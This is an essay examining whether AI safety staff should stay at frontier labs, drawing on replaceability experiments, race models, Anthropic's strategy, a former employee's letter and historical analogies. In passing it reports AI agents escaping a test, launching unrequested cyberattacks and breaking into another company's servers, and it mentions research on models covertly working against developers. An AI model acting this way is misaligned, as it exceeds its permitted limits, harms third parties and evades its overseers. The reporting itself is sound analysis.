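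*Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2020) tested the excuse more directly. In the experiment, 124 people each decided alone whether to kill one mouse, and another 128 decided in groups of eight, with eight mice per group. Everyone in a group chose at the same time, and anyone who chose to kill received €10. If even one person chose to kill, all eight mice died. Of those deciding alone, 46.0 percent chose to kill, compared with 58.6 percent of those in groups, a difference that was only just statistically significant. At least one person in every group chose to kill, so all the mice assigned to groups died.

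In the groups, the excuse that someone else would do it anyway was nearly always correct. If the other seven people each had a 58.6 percent chance of choosing to kill, the chance that all seven would spare the mice was about 1 in 500. Half the participants put it above 10 percent, so they overestimated how much their own choice mattered. Yet the groups killed all their mice, while people deciding alone spared more than half. Each person can be right that refusing alone would achieve nothing, even though refusing together would achieve a great deal. Similarly, a researcher may be correct that her own resignation would change little, but that tells her almost nothing about what fifty resignations would do.

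People who thought their choice was unlikely to matter were much more willing to kill. They gave their estimates after choosing, so some may have picked a number that excused their choice. However, in an earlier version of the study, *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, Falk and Szech (2017) found that spectators, who had nothing to excuse, gave similar estimates in a charity-donation version of the experiment.

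It is less clear whether a social norm can stop people from using this excuse. Björn Bartling and Yagiz Özdemir found in 2023 that people didn't use it when a norm classed the selfish choice as immoral. Ziegler and colleagues found that people used it anyway. They set up markets of five buyers and five sellers in which each trade cancelled a donation of about €1.50 for measles vaccines. Each person could trade one unit in the first version and three in the second. In the third, anyone could supply the whole market, so nobody could prevent a trade by refusing to make it. In that version, 83 percent tried to trade even when the gains were tiny, compared with 16 and 32 percent in the restricted versions. Participants considered trading about equally inappropriate in all three, so they still accepted the norm even when they didn't follow it.

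The two results may differ because people in the experiments faced different kinds of pressure. If Bartling and Özdemir are right, the excuse should be most tempting where people disagree about what is acceptable, and the effective altruists replying to Eevee did disagree. Habryka wanted career choices to affect a person's standing in the community, while others thought it could be very good for people worried about AI to work at the companies. The experiments show that the excuse can influence behaviour, but they don't show that it explains why safety staff stay, because none of them involved a job that people believed was doing good.

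*Consumption Choices and Policy Preferences under Social Interdependence* (Holzmann, 2026) describes a newer experiment that tested the effect of reading this argument. In a survey, Germans chose between cheaper products and ones with lower carbon emissions, for example between a flight and a train ride. *Excuse My Behavior* (Danzer and Holzmann, 2025) gives the sample as 2,414 people. Some participants read that if they didn't take the flight, someone else might. They were more likely to choose the high-emission options than people who read nothing extra, but not significantly more likely than people who read only neutral facts about the situation.

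Other participants read that if they didn't take the flight, the seat might stay empty. This excuse made the selfish choice even easier than the other one did, though the two rest on opposite assumptions about what other people will do.

### Using the argument in both directions

Each participant in that survey saw only one of the excuses, so nobody had to reconcile them, but safety staff sometimes have to. A researcher might say "I would be replaced" when someone asks about the company's risks, and "no one else would do this" when someone asks about her safety work. She then needs to explain why she would be easy to replace in one case but not the other.

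Suppose a safety employee's job does 4 units of good and 10 units of harm, and a replacement would do 90 percent of each. Her own contribution is then 0.4 units of good and 1 unit of harm. Replaceability makes the job much less harmful, but it can make a harmful job good only if the replacement would do a larger share of the harm than of the good. If a replacement would still do 90 percent of the harm but only half of the good, she contributes 2 units of good and 1 of harm, and should stay unless she could do more good elsewhere.

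That difference is hard to defend when the good and the harm come from the same piece of work. Shah's team found a training method that discourages cheating and may also make models more capable. If nobody else would have found it, nobody else would have produced any extra capability either. The same goes for an unusually good safety report that gets a model released sooner. The more exceptional a researcher is, the less plausibly she can say that someone else would have caused the side effects of her work.

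The percentages can differ when the good someone does depends on something the company doesn't hire for. Two candidates may be equally good at running safety tests, but only one will object when a manager wants to skip some. The company gets much the same product from either, and George's argument for taking the job works here even if nobody works badly.

They can also differ when the harm comes mainly from other people's jobs. If a company has hundreds of capabilities researchers and a long queue of applicants, one safety researcher's departure may hardly slow it down. If her post stayed empty, her safety work would be lost, but the company would carry on and most of the danger would remain, so this isn't strictly replacement. This is probably the best version of the argument, and it is most convincing for scarce senior specialists whose work does little to speed up the product.

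Some jobs may also offer chances to do good that don't exist elsewhere. Eevee gives the example of promoting self-regulation in the AI industry from within a company. But Habryka warned that a company can label a job "AI safety" when the work mainly increases revenue, so the test has to be based on a person's daily work rather than their job title.

The replaceability argument also applies to people who leave and people who tell them to. Someone who resigns can't claim to have removed all the harm their job did if the company fills the post the following month. A critic who calls safety researchers' good work replaceable, but holds them fully responsible for speeding up the AI race, is as inconsistent as a researcher who takes full credit for the good work but calls the harm replaceable.

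The advice to ask the employer is useful here, as long as the researcher asks her manager both what would happen to her project if she left and what would happen to the next release. If the project would end and the release would go ahead on time, she has a good reason to stay. If someone else would take over the project next week, she has a much weaker one. If the project would end but the release would slip by three months, her work may also be helping the company release sooner, which weakens her case for staying.

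## "Better us than a less careful company"

The argument that someone less careful would otherwise do the work can justify a whole company as well as a job. Anthropic makes this argument about itself in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026), which Carlsmith joined the company to help write. It calls the company's strategy a "calculated bet" and argues that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to leave it to developers who care less about safety. It also says that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would be developing AI with more caution and less commercial pressure.

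The bet is a good one only if all of these are true:

- Someone will build powerful AI whether or not this company does.
- Some companies are more careful than others.
- The leading company's care changes how likely a catastrophe is.
- Joining the race adds less risk than it removes.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls humanity's passage to powerful AI "inevitable". Even if he is right, its timing could still change. A company that brings a catastrophe forward by two years does serious harm even if someone else would have caused it later, because everyone loses two years of life and researchers lose two years in which they might have prevented it.

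Companies probably differ in how careful they are, but the difference may not matter much. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thinks the best available company can still not be good enough. He rates Anthropic highly if the safety problems are hard but solvable with its methods, and thinks things look grim for everyone if they are harder. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) similarly distinguishes optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios. A careful leader helps most in the intermediate ones, because a fairly careless company will probably manage if safety is easy, and even a careful one will fail if it is impossible.

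### A break-even calculation

Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent if the careful company leads and 30 percent if anyone else does. (I have made these numbers up.) If the company didn't exist, the risk would be 30 percent. If it does exist, and has a 20 percent chance of leading, the risk is:

0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 30% = 28%

The company's presence therefore lowers the risk by 2 points, which is its chance of leading multiplied by the 10-point gap between its risk and its rivals'. But an extra competitor may also make everyone hurry. If the hurry adds 2 points whoever wins, the company's presence leaves the total risk unchanged. If it adds 3, the total is 31 percent, 1 point higher than it would be without the company.

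The margin is narrow because the company's care helps only in the one case in five where it leads, while the hurry does damage in every case. The margin also shrinks as the gap in safety between the company and its rivals narrows. If rivals would cause a catastrophe 22 percent of the time instead of 30, the company would lower the risk by only 0.4 percentage points.

A careful company might also do some good without leading, by influencing its rivals. Amodei (2026) calls this the "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, and it resembles the influence Karnofsky described. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few recruits do this, those companies nearly always take more interest in the practice. If this lowered the risk from rivals from 30 percent to 28 percent, it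 would remove another 1.6 points of risk, nearly doubling the benefit.

Amodei says this works better for the leading company, and admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He thinks Anthropic's record shows that the strategy has worked overall. Outsiders can check some of the practices that other companies copied, but whether he is right depends on how much Anthropic sped up the field. That is the hardest part to estimate, because nobody can observe how fast the field would have moved without Anthropic.

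The calculation is slightly different for safety staff. Capabilities staff mainly raise the company's chance of leading, while a safety researcher mainly lowers the 20 percent. This fits Carlsmith's view that a job can do good even at a harmful company. If her team lowers the figure to 18, that removes 0.4 points, provided the work doesn't also speed things up. So she doesn't need "better us than them" to justify her job, although she may find it comforting.

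The argument also sets no upper limit on acceptable risk. It would justify staying at a company with a 50 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if its rivals' chance were 70 percent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly warns that government officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

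### What an extra competitor does to a race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a simple model of such a race in *Racing to the precipice*. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, meaning how fast it could go without precautions, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winning AI is safe with probability equal to its team's s.

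In the model, a team scores 1 if it wins safely and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team scores 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity. At e = 0, the team doesn't mind who wins as long as they win safely, and at e = 1, it thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. To overtake, the runner-up has to choose a safety level just below s − Δ, and that is also its expected score. If it lets the leader win, it expects s(1 − e). Overtaking is worthwhile when

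s − Δ > s(1 − e), or s > Δ/e

The leader's safety level can therefore be at most Δ/e. (If Δ/e is above 1, the leader can be completely safe.) With a lead of 0.4 and enmity of 0.5, the safety level is 0.8 and the chance of disaster is 20 percent. If a newcomer cuts the lead to 0.2, safety falls to 0.4 and the chance of disaster rises to 60 percent. If enmity then halves to 0.25, the chance returns to 20 percent.

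A newcomer can also make this race safer if it is capable enough to open up a big lead. People who want a careful company to be well ahead are hoping for roughly this. But *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A lead that small doesn't make the race much safer.

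The model leaves out the main point in Anthropic's favour, because its teams differ only in capability and not in how careful they are by nature. It can therefore show the harm done by an extra competitor, but not any benefit from that competitor being conscientious. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that the model also assumes a disaster is equally bad for every company. This is reasonable if the disaster is extinction.

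Later models differ on whether a bigger danger would make companies slow down. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), it wouldn't, because everyone suffers the catastrophe whoever causes it, so it doesn't affect the comparison between moving first and moving second. But *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms race indefinitely when the risk is low, but not when it is high.

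The models also differ about secrecy. *Racing to the precipice* finds, surprisingly, that danger increases when teams know more about each other, whereas Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make it harder to keep to a slower pace. This is probably because the teams in the first model choose once and can't make agreements, so knowing that a rival is close only gives them a reason to cut corners. Companies that have agreed to slow down need to know whether the others are slowing down too.

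### The prisoner's dilemma

Races like this resemble the prisoner's dilemma in game theory. Each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither raced. Some decision theorists think that when people reason in the same way, each should choose the policy they would want everyone to follow. On that view, Anthropic should drop out, because it would want every company to do so.

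Carlsmith answers this in a footnote to the post about his move, saying that some people in the race, and some who might join it, profess beliefs and intentions that suggest they would go ahead whatever anyone else did. Their choices don't follow the same reasoning as Anthropic's, so Anthropic can't treat its own decision as a guide to theirs. He adds in another footnote that people can misuse the claim that others will build it anyway, for example if they mostly "want to be part of the action".

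Carlsmith's answer is a good reply to anyone who thinks Anthropic should close tomorrow, but it only supports going fast enough to stay ahead of the companies that would race regardless. How fast that is depends on who they are and how far behind. If the only such company is a year behind, the others could spend most of that year on safety without losing the lead.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) proposes pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and using the time to seek an international agreement. He would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing to it. Amodei thinks a pause is infeasible and undesirable, partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

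Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* takes a position between the two. It warns that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if the least cautious developers used it to catch up, and that a pause by one lab would mostly change who was in front. But Anthropic expects that it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, which in the dilemma means cooperating if it could see the other players' choices. Such cooperation seems less far-fetched than it did when Carlsmith wrote his footnote in 2025, now that OpenAI's chief scientist has also said labs can't keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

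### Three companies that each meant to be the careful one

Anthropic was not the first frontier company to reason this way. Shane Legg, who cofounded DeepMind in 2010, said in a 2011 interview that AI was his number one risk for the century. His cofounder Demis Hassabis has said on the company's podcast that he always imagined pausing the push for better performance as AGI came close, so that scientists could study the systems in detail. Such a pause would have little effect unless the company was at or near the front of the field.

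OpenAI's founders applied the argument to Google, which had recently bought DeepMind. In a May 2015 email later made public through a lawsuit, Sam Altman told Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. When OpenAI launched that December, it said the world would need a leading research institution that could put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests. Anthropic's founders later left OpenAI because they thought it paid too little attention to safety, according to IT之家's *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026), a Chinese report based on a *Business Insider* story.

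Each group may have been right about the company before it. But three attempts to put a careful company in the lead have produced three competitors, and in Armstrong's model, more competitors tend to make the leader less safe. The repetition also shows that founders' sincere belief that they will be the careful ones is weak evidence that they will be.

OpenAI's 2018 charter promised that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. This follows from the "better us" argument, because someone who only wants a careful company to win shouldn't mind which one it is. But the promise is hard to apply when each company believes it is the careful one.

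### How Anthropic's position on the frontier changed

In March 2023, Anthropic wrote that it generally didn't publish its capabilities research because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but used it for safety research, and released it only once the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed.

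At that time Anthropic's main reason for building large models was research. Some dangers might appear only in systems close to human level, and some safety methods worked only on large models. This reasoning supports staying near the frontier but doesn't require leading. A commenter in *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, a forum discussion of the document, recalled an Anthropic employee saying something similar, that the company wanted to stay near the front without leading, to avoid speeding up the race. The commenter still worried that Anthropic and OpenAI were speeding each other up.

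In *Anthropic*, his notes on the 2023 document, Andy Matuschak found it troubling that the company hadn't discussed anyone's incentives. He wrote that its founders, funders and employees would all face enormous pressure to accelerate, and that a claim that they would resist it needed a proper defence.

By January 2026, *Claude's Constitution* described the bet as having safety-focused labs "at the frontier", and Askell and colleagues wrote that commercial success was central to Anthropic's mission. In October, Amodei went further, telling the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin that the forces behind the race to the top are "hugely more effective" when the company is at the frontier, and that he had learned this lesson repeatedly. Mowshowitz reproduces this public reply. One of Calvin's complaints was about an Anthropic comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei agreed that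 this and two other items on Calvin's list could have been handled better.

Meanwhile, Anthropic had begun asking for a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly, because AI was speeding up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Two months after the piece was published, he announced a delay to Anthropic's next big training run.

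A company can reasonably change its mind when the facts change, and Carlsmith defends Anthropic for doing so. He thinks its early reluctance was genuine, because it made sacrifices to avoid pushing the frontier of AI, and that giving up a sincere intention is different from breaking a promise. But Anthropic's reasons changed along with its policy. In 2023 it wanted access to powerful models to study them, and by 2026 it also wanted to lead the field so it could influence its rivals. Amodei's evidence for the newer reason is the experience of Anthropic itself, which had already chosen to compete.

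### Shaya Zarkesh's letter

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024 to research how to train models to use computers, and later led a team that built infrastructure for other researchers. He was not on the safety staff. He resigned in about August 2026, partly because he no longer felt confident that the world was better off with Anthropic in it. He then had hundreds of conversations with people at other labs, in AI safety and in the media. In November, he explained in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) how those conversations had changed his mind.

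He grants that Anthropic's founders were sincere. He believes the company selects altruistic people and that Amodei cares immensely about the world. But if Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do good, there is an altruistic case for keeping it ahead, and compromising on safety to stay there becomes easier to justify. He gradually became disturbed by how strong a reason people at Anthropic needed before they would risk falling behind.

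According to Zarkesh, the company was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then wanted to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and finally came to see pushing towards self-improving AI as desirable. The documents fit the first part of this story fairly well, but Amodei says publicly that companies should approach self-improving AI very carefully, if at all, and he wants laws to limit it. Zarkesh may be describing attitudes inside the company that differ from its public statements, but outsiders can't check this.

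He credits Anthropic with setting an example for other companies on safety and openness, sharing useful alignment research, helping politicians with regulation and making far more people aware of the risks. He also praises the sacrifices it made in 2026 and accepts that a competitive position gives it real influence.

Still, he finds Anthropic's overall effect hard to justify. He thinks it has sped up the race by advancing the frontier and putting pressure on OpenAI and Google, and that it has helped China through distillation, in which developers train a model on a better model's answers. He is more concerned that Anthropic's "dogmatic and hawkish" attitude to its competitors and China has hindered cooperation.

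Zarkesh thinks these two kinds of harm are connected. Anthropic justifies pushing the frontier largely by saying it doesn't trust anyone else to lead. This gives the company an incentive to keep thinking badly of its rivals, especially Altman and OpenAI, because a kinder view would make its acceleration harder to defend. Likewise, in the break-even calculation, four-fifths of the careful company's benefit disappeared when the rivals' risk fell from 30 percent to 22.

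He says individuals feel this incentive too. People who see themselves as altruists find it extremely uncomfortable to consider that their work may be doing harm. As he saw other companies come to share Anthropic's concerns, he found that possibility harder to dismiss. He was surrounded by intelligent, well-meaning people who shared many of his biases. Even while he was questioning the company's impact, he says, "I didn't fully appreciate the extent of my own motivated reasoning until I left."

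This testimony is useful because Zarkesh says what the bias was about. EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026) quotes him as calling his earlier view of Altman "far too cynical". But people who resign also like to think they were right, and IT之家 reports that his conversations made him surer that leaving was the correct choice. Some of those conversations were with employees of rival labs, who presumably wanted to seem trustworthy, so friendly company may have influenced his new view as well as his old one.

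People at Anthropic can have an incentive to distrust OpenAI and still be right to distrust it. Anthropic's founders used to work there, and Zarkesh accepts that there are historical reasons for their attitude. Staff can only tell whether their view of a rival is fair by looking at what the rival does.

Zarkesh's main example is OpenAI's decision to publish its models' perplexity losses, which measure how well the models predict text and are among the industry's most closely guarded figures. He calls this a "true olive branch" because OpenAI had no guarantee that anyone would reciprocate. He thinks it could help the labs agree on a pace, but concedes that OpenAI may expect to benefit from a system based on perplexity, and that perplexity is only a rough guide to how much harm a model can do. Any system will have faults and favour some companies over others, so Anthropic will always have reasonable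 arguments against the one proposed, and may find it hard to tell whether it is really objecting to the loss of its lead.

He urges his former colleagues to spend time with people elsewhere in the industry, as he did, and wants Amodei and Altman to talk to each other more. He writes that leading by example is difficult after "you have alienated the people you are trying to influence". In Armstrong's terms, he is asking Anthropic to reduce enmity, which in the model can improve safety as much as a longer lead.

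The EconoTimes report includes no response from Anthropic. The closest thing to one is Amodei's reply to Calvin the month before the letter, which said that Anthropic had made many choices in the past year that helped safety and cost it money, and that these far outweighed the items on Calvin's list. This is a fair answer to anyone who says the company never makes sacrifices, but it doesn't answer Zarkesh, who praises the sacrifices and asks whether Anthropic can still judge its rivals fairly when it has so much at stake.

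### When the original reason disappears

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the Manhattan Project at Los Alamos in 1944. He hated the idea of an atomic bomb, but he feared Germany would build one and thought only the threat of retaliation could stop Hitler from using it. This is the most persuasive form of the "better us than them" argument. When he learned late that year that the Germans had abandoned their project, he asked to leave, and he was gone by Christmas.

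Nearly all of Rotblat's colleagues stayed, and his 1985 essay, *Leaving the Bomb Project*, lists the reasons they gave him. The most common was scientific curiosity. They wanted to see whether the calculations were right, and only then argue about whether to use the bomb. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. A few agreed that the work should stop but feared for their careers. Robert Wilson, who led the physics research division, held a meeting about the bomb's effect on civilisation, where Robert Oppenheimer persuaded people that the world needed to know about the weapon before it designed the United Nations. Wilson later wished he had walked away when Germany surrendered, but said the idea hadn't occurred to him at the time.

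Some of these reasons were serious. Ending a war sooner can save a great many lives, and a scientist who believed the bomb would do so wasn't necessarily making excuses. But hardly anyone had joined for that reason, and it became important just when the scientists' original reason no longer applied.

Rotblat's own motives weren't simple either. His wife was trapped in Poland, and he agreed to give worry about her as his public reason for leaving. He also came to think that his reason for joining was partly a rationalisation, because deterrence wouldn't have worked on someone like Hitler. But he still left when the premise of his argument for joining failed, as that argument implied he should.

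His case suggests that safety staff could test their reasons by asking whether they would still want to stay if the premise that brought them to the company turned out to be false. Someone who joined Anthropic because its rivals were reckless could imagine those rivals adopting the same standards. Anthropic would then no longer reduce risk by leading. If she would stay anyway, something else is keeping her there. It may be a good reason, such as research she couldn't do elsewhere, but she should ask whether it would have persuaded her to join.

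Zarkesh's letter is an odd case for this test, because he has found a new reason for Anthropic to exist but no longer wants to work there. He thinks the company is now so well placed to influence how AI develops that the original premise, a low opinion of its competitors, is no longer needed to justify its existence.

Critics can take the test as well. Someone who condemns Anthropic for speeding up the race should think somewhat better of it when it delays a training run. If their opinion doesn't change, speed was probably not their main objection.

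## Influence from the inside

A safety researcher who doubts that her company is better than its rivals still has a reason to stay if she can make it behave better than it otherwise would. People usually put this as "I can do more from inside". The phrase covers several activities, and one can work even if the others fail.

### Four ways to reduce risk from inside

| Route | What must be true | What would show that it had worked |
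|---|---|---|
| Safety research on frontier models | The work needs access that outsiders can't get, and someone uses the results | A company trains or guards a model differently because of a finding |
| Shaping release decisions | Managers listen before they decide, and will accept some delay or lost revenue | A company postpones, restricts or cancels a release after staff object |
| Collective pressure | Enough people take part, and upsetting them would be costly | Managers give way on something they had resisted, with no other obvious cause |
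| Warning outsiders | The employee sees the danger in time, can prove it, and reaches someone able to act | A regulator, auditor or journalist acts on something only insiders knew |

Research depends less on managers' cooperation than other kinds of inside influence do. If a researcher publishes a good way to catch a deceptive model, people at other companies can use it even if her own managers ignore it. Research can also change what her own company does. In his reply to Calvin, which Mowshowitz reproduces, Amodei said that Anthropic put very strong biological safeguards on its models, at some commercial cost, partly because of worrying results in trials of how much the models could help someone build a weapon.

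However, some of this research no longer requires a job at a lab. Apollo Research, an independent organisation, studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the organisation's joint work with OpenAI, which included testing OpenAI's methods for training models not to do so.

Influence over releases is harder to see. Shah's team at Google DeepMind can only advise, so it has to persuade people. If a researcher talks a manager out of a bad plan over lunch, there is no cancelled launch to point to afterwards, but there would also be none if the manager had ignored her.

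Pressure and warnings depend more on how much a company fears losing people, and on what it does to those who annoy it.

### Why being able to leave gives people more say

The economist Albert Hirschman supplied the usual vocabulary in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When an organisation gets worse, its customers or members can leave, which he called exit, or they can try "to change, rather than to escape from, an objectionable state of affairs", which he called voice. Loyalty is an attachment that keeps people from leaving straight away, which gives voice a chance to work.

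Hirschman got the idea from the Nigerian railways, which kept performing badly even though they were losing business to lorries. The customers who cared most about good service were the ones who switched, so the railways lost their fiercest critics, and the lost fares mattered little because the railways could rely on public money. A lab could lose its most worried researchers in the same way, and then face less criticism from inside.

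Hirschman also thought that managers can easily ignore people who are unable to leave. An easy exit makes people less willing to speak up, but the possibility that they might leave makes managers more likely to listen when they do.

Suppose a team leader asks for a delay that would cost her company $10 million, and losing her would cost it $50 million. (These figures are invented.) If a refusal would raise the chance that she leaves from 5 to 45 percent, the expected cost of refusing is:

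(0.45 − 0.05) × $50 million = $20 million

The company should therefore grant the delay, even if its managers think she is wrong about the danger. If she would stay whatever they said, or had already decided to leave, the company would expect to lose nothing by refusing, so the threat works only when her decision depends on theirs.

Managers may agree simply because she convinces them. Persuasion helps less, though, when they already accept that the danger is real but disagree with her about how much to sacrifice to reduce it, which seems to be common at these companies.

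Two of the usual reasons for staying are hard to combine: that someone else would do the job just as well, and that the company listens to the employee because it needs her. If the company could easily replace her, it would lose little when she left, so her threat to leave would be weak. She could still influence people by being persuasive or well liked.

Top researchers currently have this kind of leverage. In *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, Curi (2026) reports that competition for them has pushed the largest pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. An OpenAI investor told her that AI chief executives have to prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep their best people. Executives may put up with public criticism from these researchers partly for other reasons, since many labs began with scientific cultures that prized openness, and an OpenAI spokesperson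 called internal debate "a good thing". The leverage may not last, though. Calvin's complaints about Anthropic include that Claude now leads 26 percent of the company's AI development tasks. As AI takes over more of the research, a company will lose less when a researcher leaves.

Another weakness of exit is that people who leave often don't say why. Amodei's request that recruits tell rivals why they chose Anthropic is a clever remedy because it adds voice to exit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the effect but worries that candidates may praise a practice mainly to get hired, which would mislead rivals about how much recruits care about it.

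Hirschman noticed that people also can't fully exit an organisation that affects everyone. Parents who move their child to a private school still live among people educated at public schools. Likewise, leaving an AI lab makes a researcher no safer from extinction. This gives people an unselfish reason to stay in a harmful organisation, and the reason gets stronger as the organisation gets worse. Hirschman suggested, half-jokingly, that a world of dangerous states might need some officials too spineless to resign, so that somebody sensible would still be in government when a crisis came.

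### The effectiveness trap

He had the Vietnam War in mind, and drew on James Thomson's essay *How Could Vietnam Happen?*, published in *The Atlantic* in April 1968. Thomson tried to explain why so many officials who doubted the war had said so little. An East Asia specialist, he had watched such officials at work while serving in the State Department and the White House under Kennedy and Johnson, and left in 1966.

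Part of Thomson's answer was the "effectiveness trap." An official sits in a meeting with very powerful people who are about to make a mistake. If he objects, they may stop inviting him, so he keeps quiet to stay effective on a later issue. When that issue arrives, the same arguments for keeping quiet apply. Thomson found this habit among ambitious young men, but also among some of the most senior officials, who stayed silent to keep their connection with power even though their wealth and reputations were secure.

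He described a second process, the domestication of dissenters. George Ball, the under secretary of state, repeatedly argued against escalation, and his colleagues came to treat him as the in-house devil's advocate. Ball could feel he had fought for what was right, the others could feel they had given his side a full hearing, and the escalation continued. Hirschman added that a dissenter in this role becomes predictable, so others can discount his views in advance. By agreeing to stay on the team, he also gives up his strongest weapon, the threat to resign in protest.

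Safety staff at Anthropic don't closely resemble Thomson's silent officials. Hubinger and Marks have said publicly that their employer's technology might kill everyone. Safety staff could more easily end up like Ball, if the company comes to treat warnings of extinction as something they say from time to time.

Leaving should also be easier for AI researchers than for the officials Thomson described. He noted that American officials, unlike British ministers, have no seat in parliament to return to after they resign, so leaving can end their influence. A safety researcher can go to a university, a government institute or an independent evaluator, and may be able to keep studying the same models.

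He doesn't show that speaking out would have stopped the war, and Ball's objections didn't stop it. The silent officials may therefore have been right that objecting was useless, but if so, they had little influence to preserve by staying silent.

### Arendt and the lesser evil

The political philosopher Hannah Arendt raised a different objection to staying in *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship* (1964). She was writing about Germans who kept their posts under the Nazis and later said they had done so to prevent something worse. She replied that "those who choose the lesser evil forget very quickly that they chose evil".

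She thought the regime had exploited this by introducing its measures against Jews gradually. At each step people went along because refusing might make matters worse, until nothing worse could happen. She also rejected the excuse that each official was only a small, replaceable cog. She argued that adults who carry out orders are supporting whoever gives them, and that a government would be helpless if large numbers of its officials withheld that support.

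The comparison with AI companies is unfair because they aren't carrying out a murder, their staff can resign safely, and someone who tests a model for dangerous abilities is trying to prevent the harm. So Arendt's argument doesn't show that safety staff should leave. But her point about forgetting applies to much milder cases. Someone who always compares the latest compromise with a worse option can accept many compromises without noticing how far she has moved from where she began. Carlsmith knew what he was choosing when he joined Anthropic, but Arendt was warning about what people forget later.

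### What safety staff have lost

In July 2023, OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment*, the company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. *Fortune* reported that month, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received anything close to that share and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests.

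Insiders probably won the promise in the first place, since it is hard to imagine OpenAI making it without senior people who wanted the work done. But the announcement set no yearly schedule and gave the team no way to enforce the promise. The team may also have lost out for reasons other than its focus on safety. Sutskever had joined the board's attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, and Altman returned within days. The team's budget depended on Sutskever's standing, so it was going to suffer after that, whatever it worked on.

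Anthropic reversed a company-wide rule. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, Anthropic would stop training a model that reached a certain threshold unless it could be certain the model would be safe, according to Semafor's summary. In February 2026 it replaced this rule with a more flexible approach. One executive told *TIME* that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Amodei has since defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

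Some safety staff may have supported the change, because the executive's reason is a version of "better us than a less careful company", which many safety researchers also believe. So this isn't clearly a case of managers overruling safety staff. But worried employees can no longer point to the rule, and have to win the argument again each time.

The third loss is more recent and much less clear. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, all from its safety organisation. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate a July incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models and was auditing the incident.

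According to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026), OpenAI said the three safety staff it fired had mishandled sensitive information. Korbak said the company told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which he considered his job, but wouldn't put that in writing. Wang said OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email, and that she had been trying to get the IT department to remove access she no longer needed. Balesni said on X that all three were fired for putting safety above OpenAI's near-term interests, while the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

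Outsiders can't tell who is right, and the three cases may have different explanations. But the effect on other staff doesn't depend much on the true reason. The three wrote in a joint letter on 8 October that staff had become afraid to speak. They have an interest in saying so, but a researcher who saw a security guard walk Korbak out would probably be more careful about what she told an auditor.

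(A fourth loss may not be one. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, explains.)

### What they may have won

The July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier" is the largest collective action by lab employees so far. A stored copy of the letter's website lists 1,171 signatories, and Nolan later put the number above 1,300. The signatories wanted the US government's help, arguing that each company and country was under too much competitive pressure to slow down alone.

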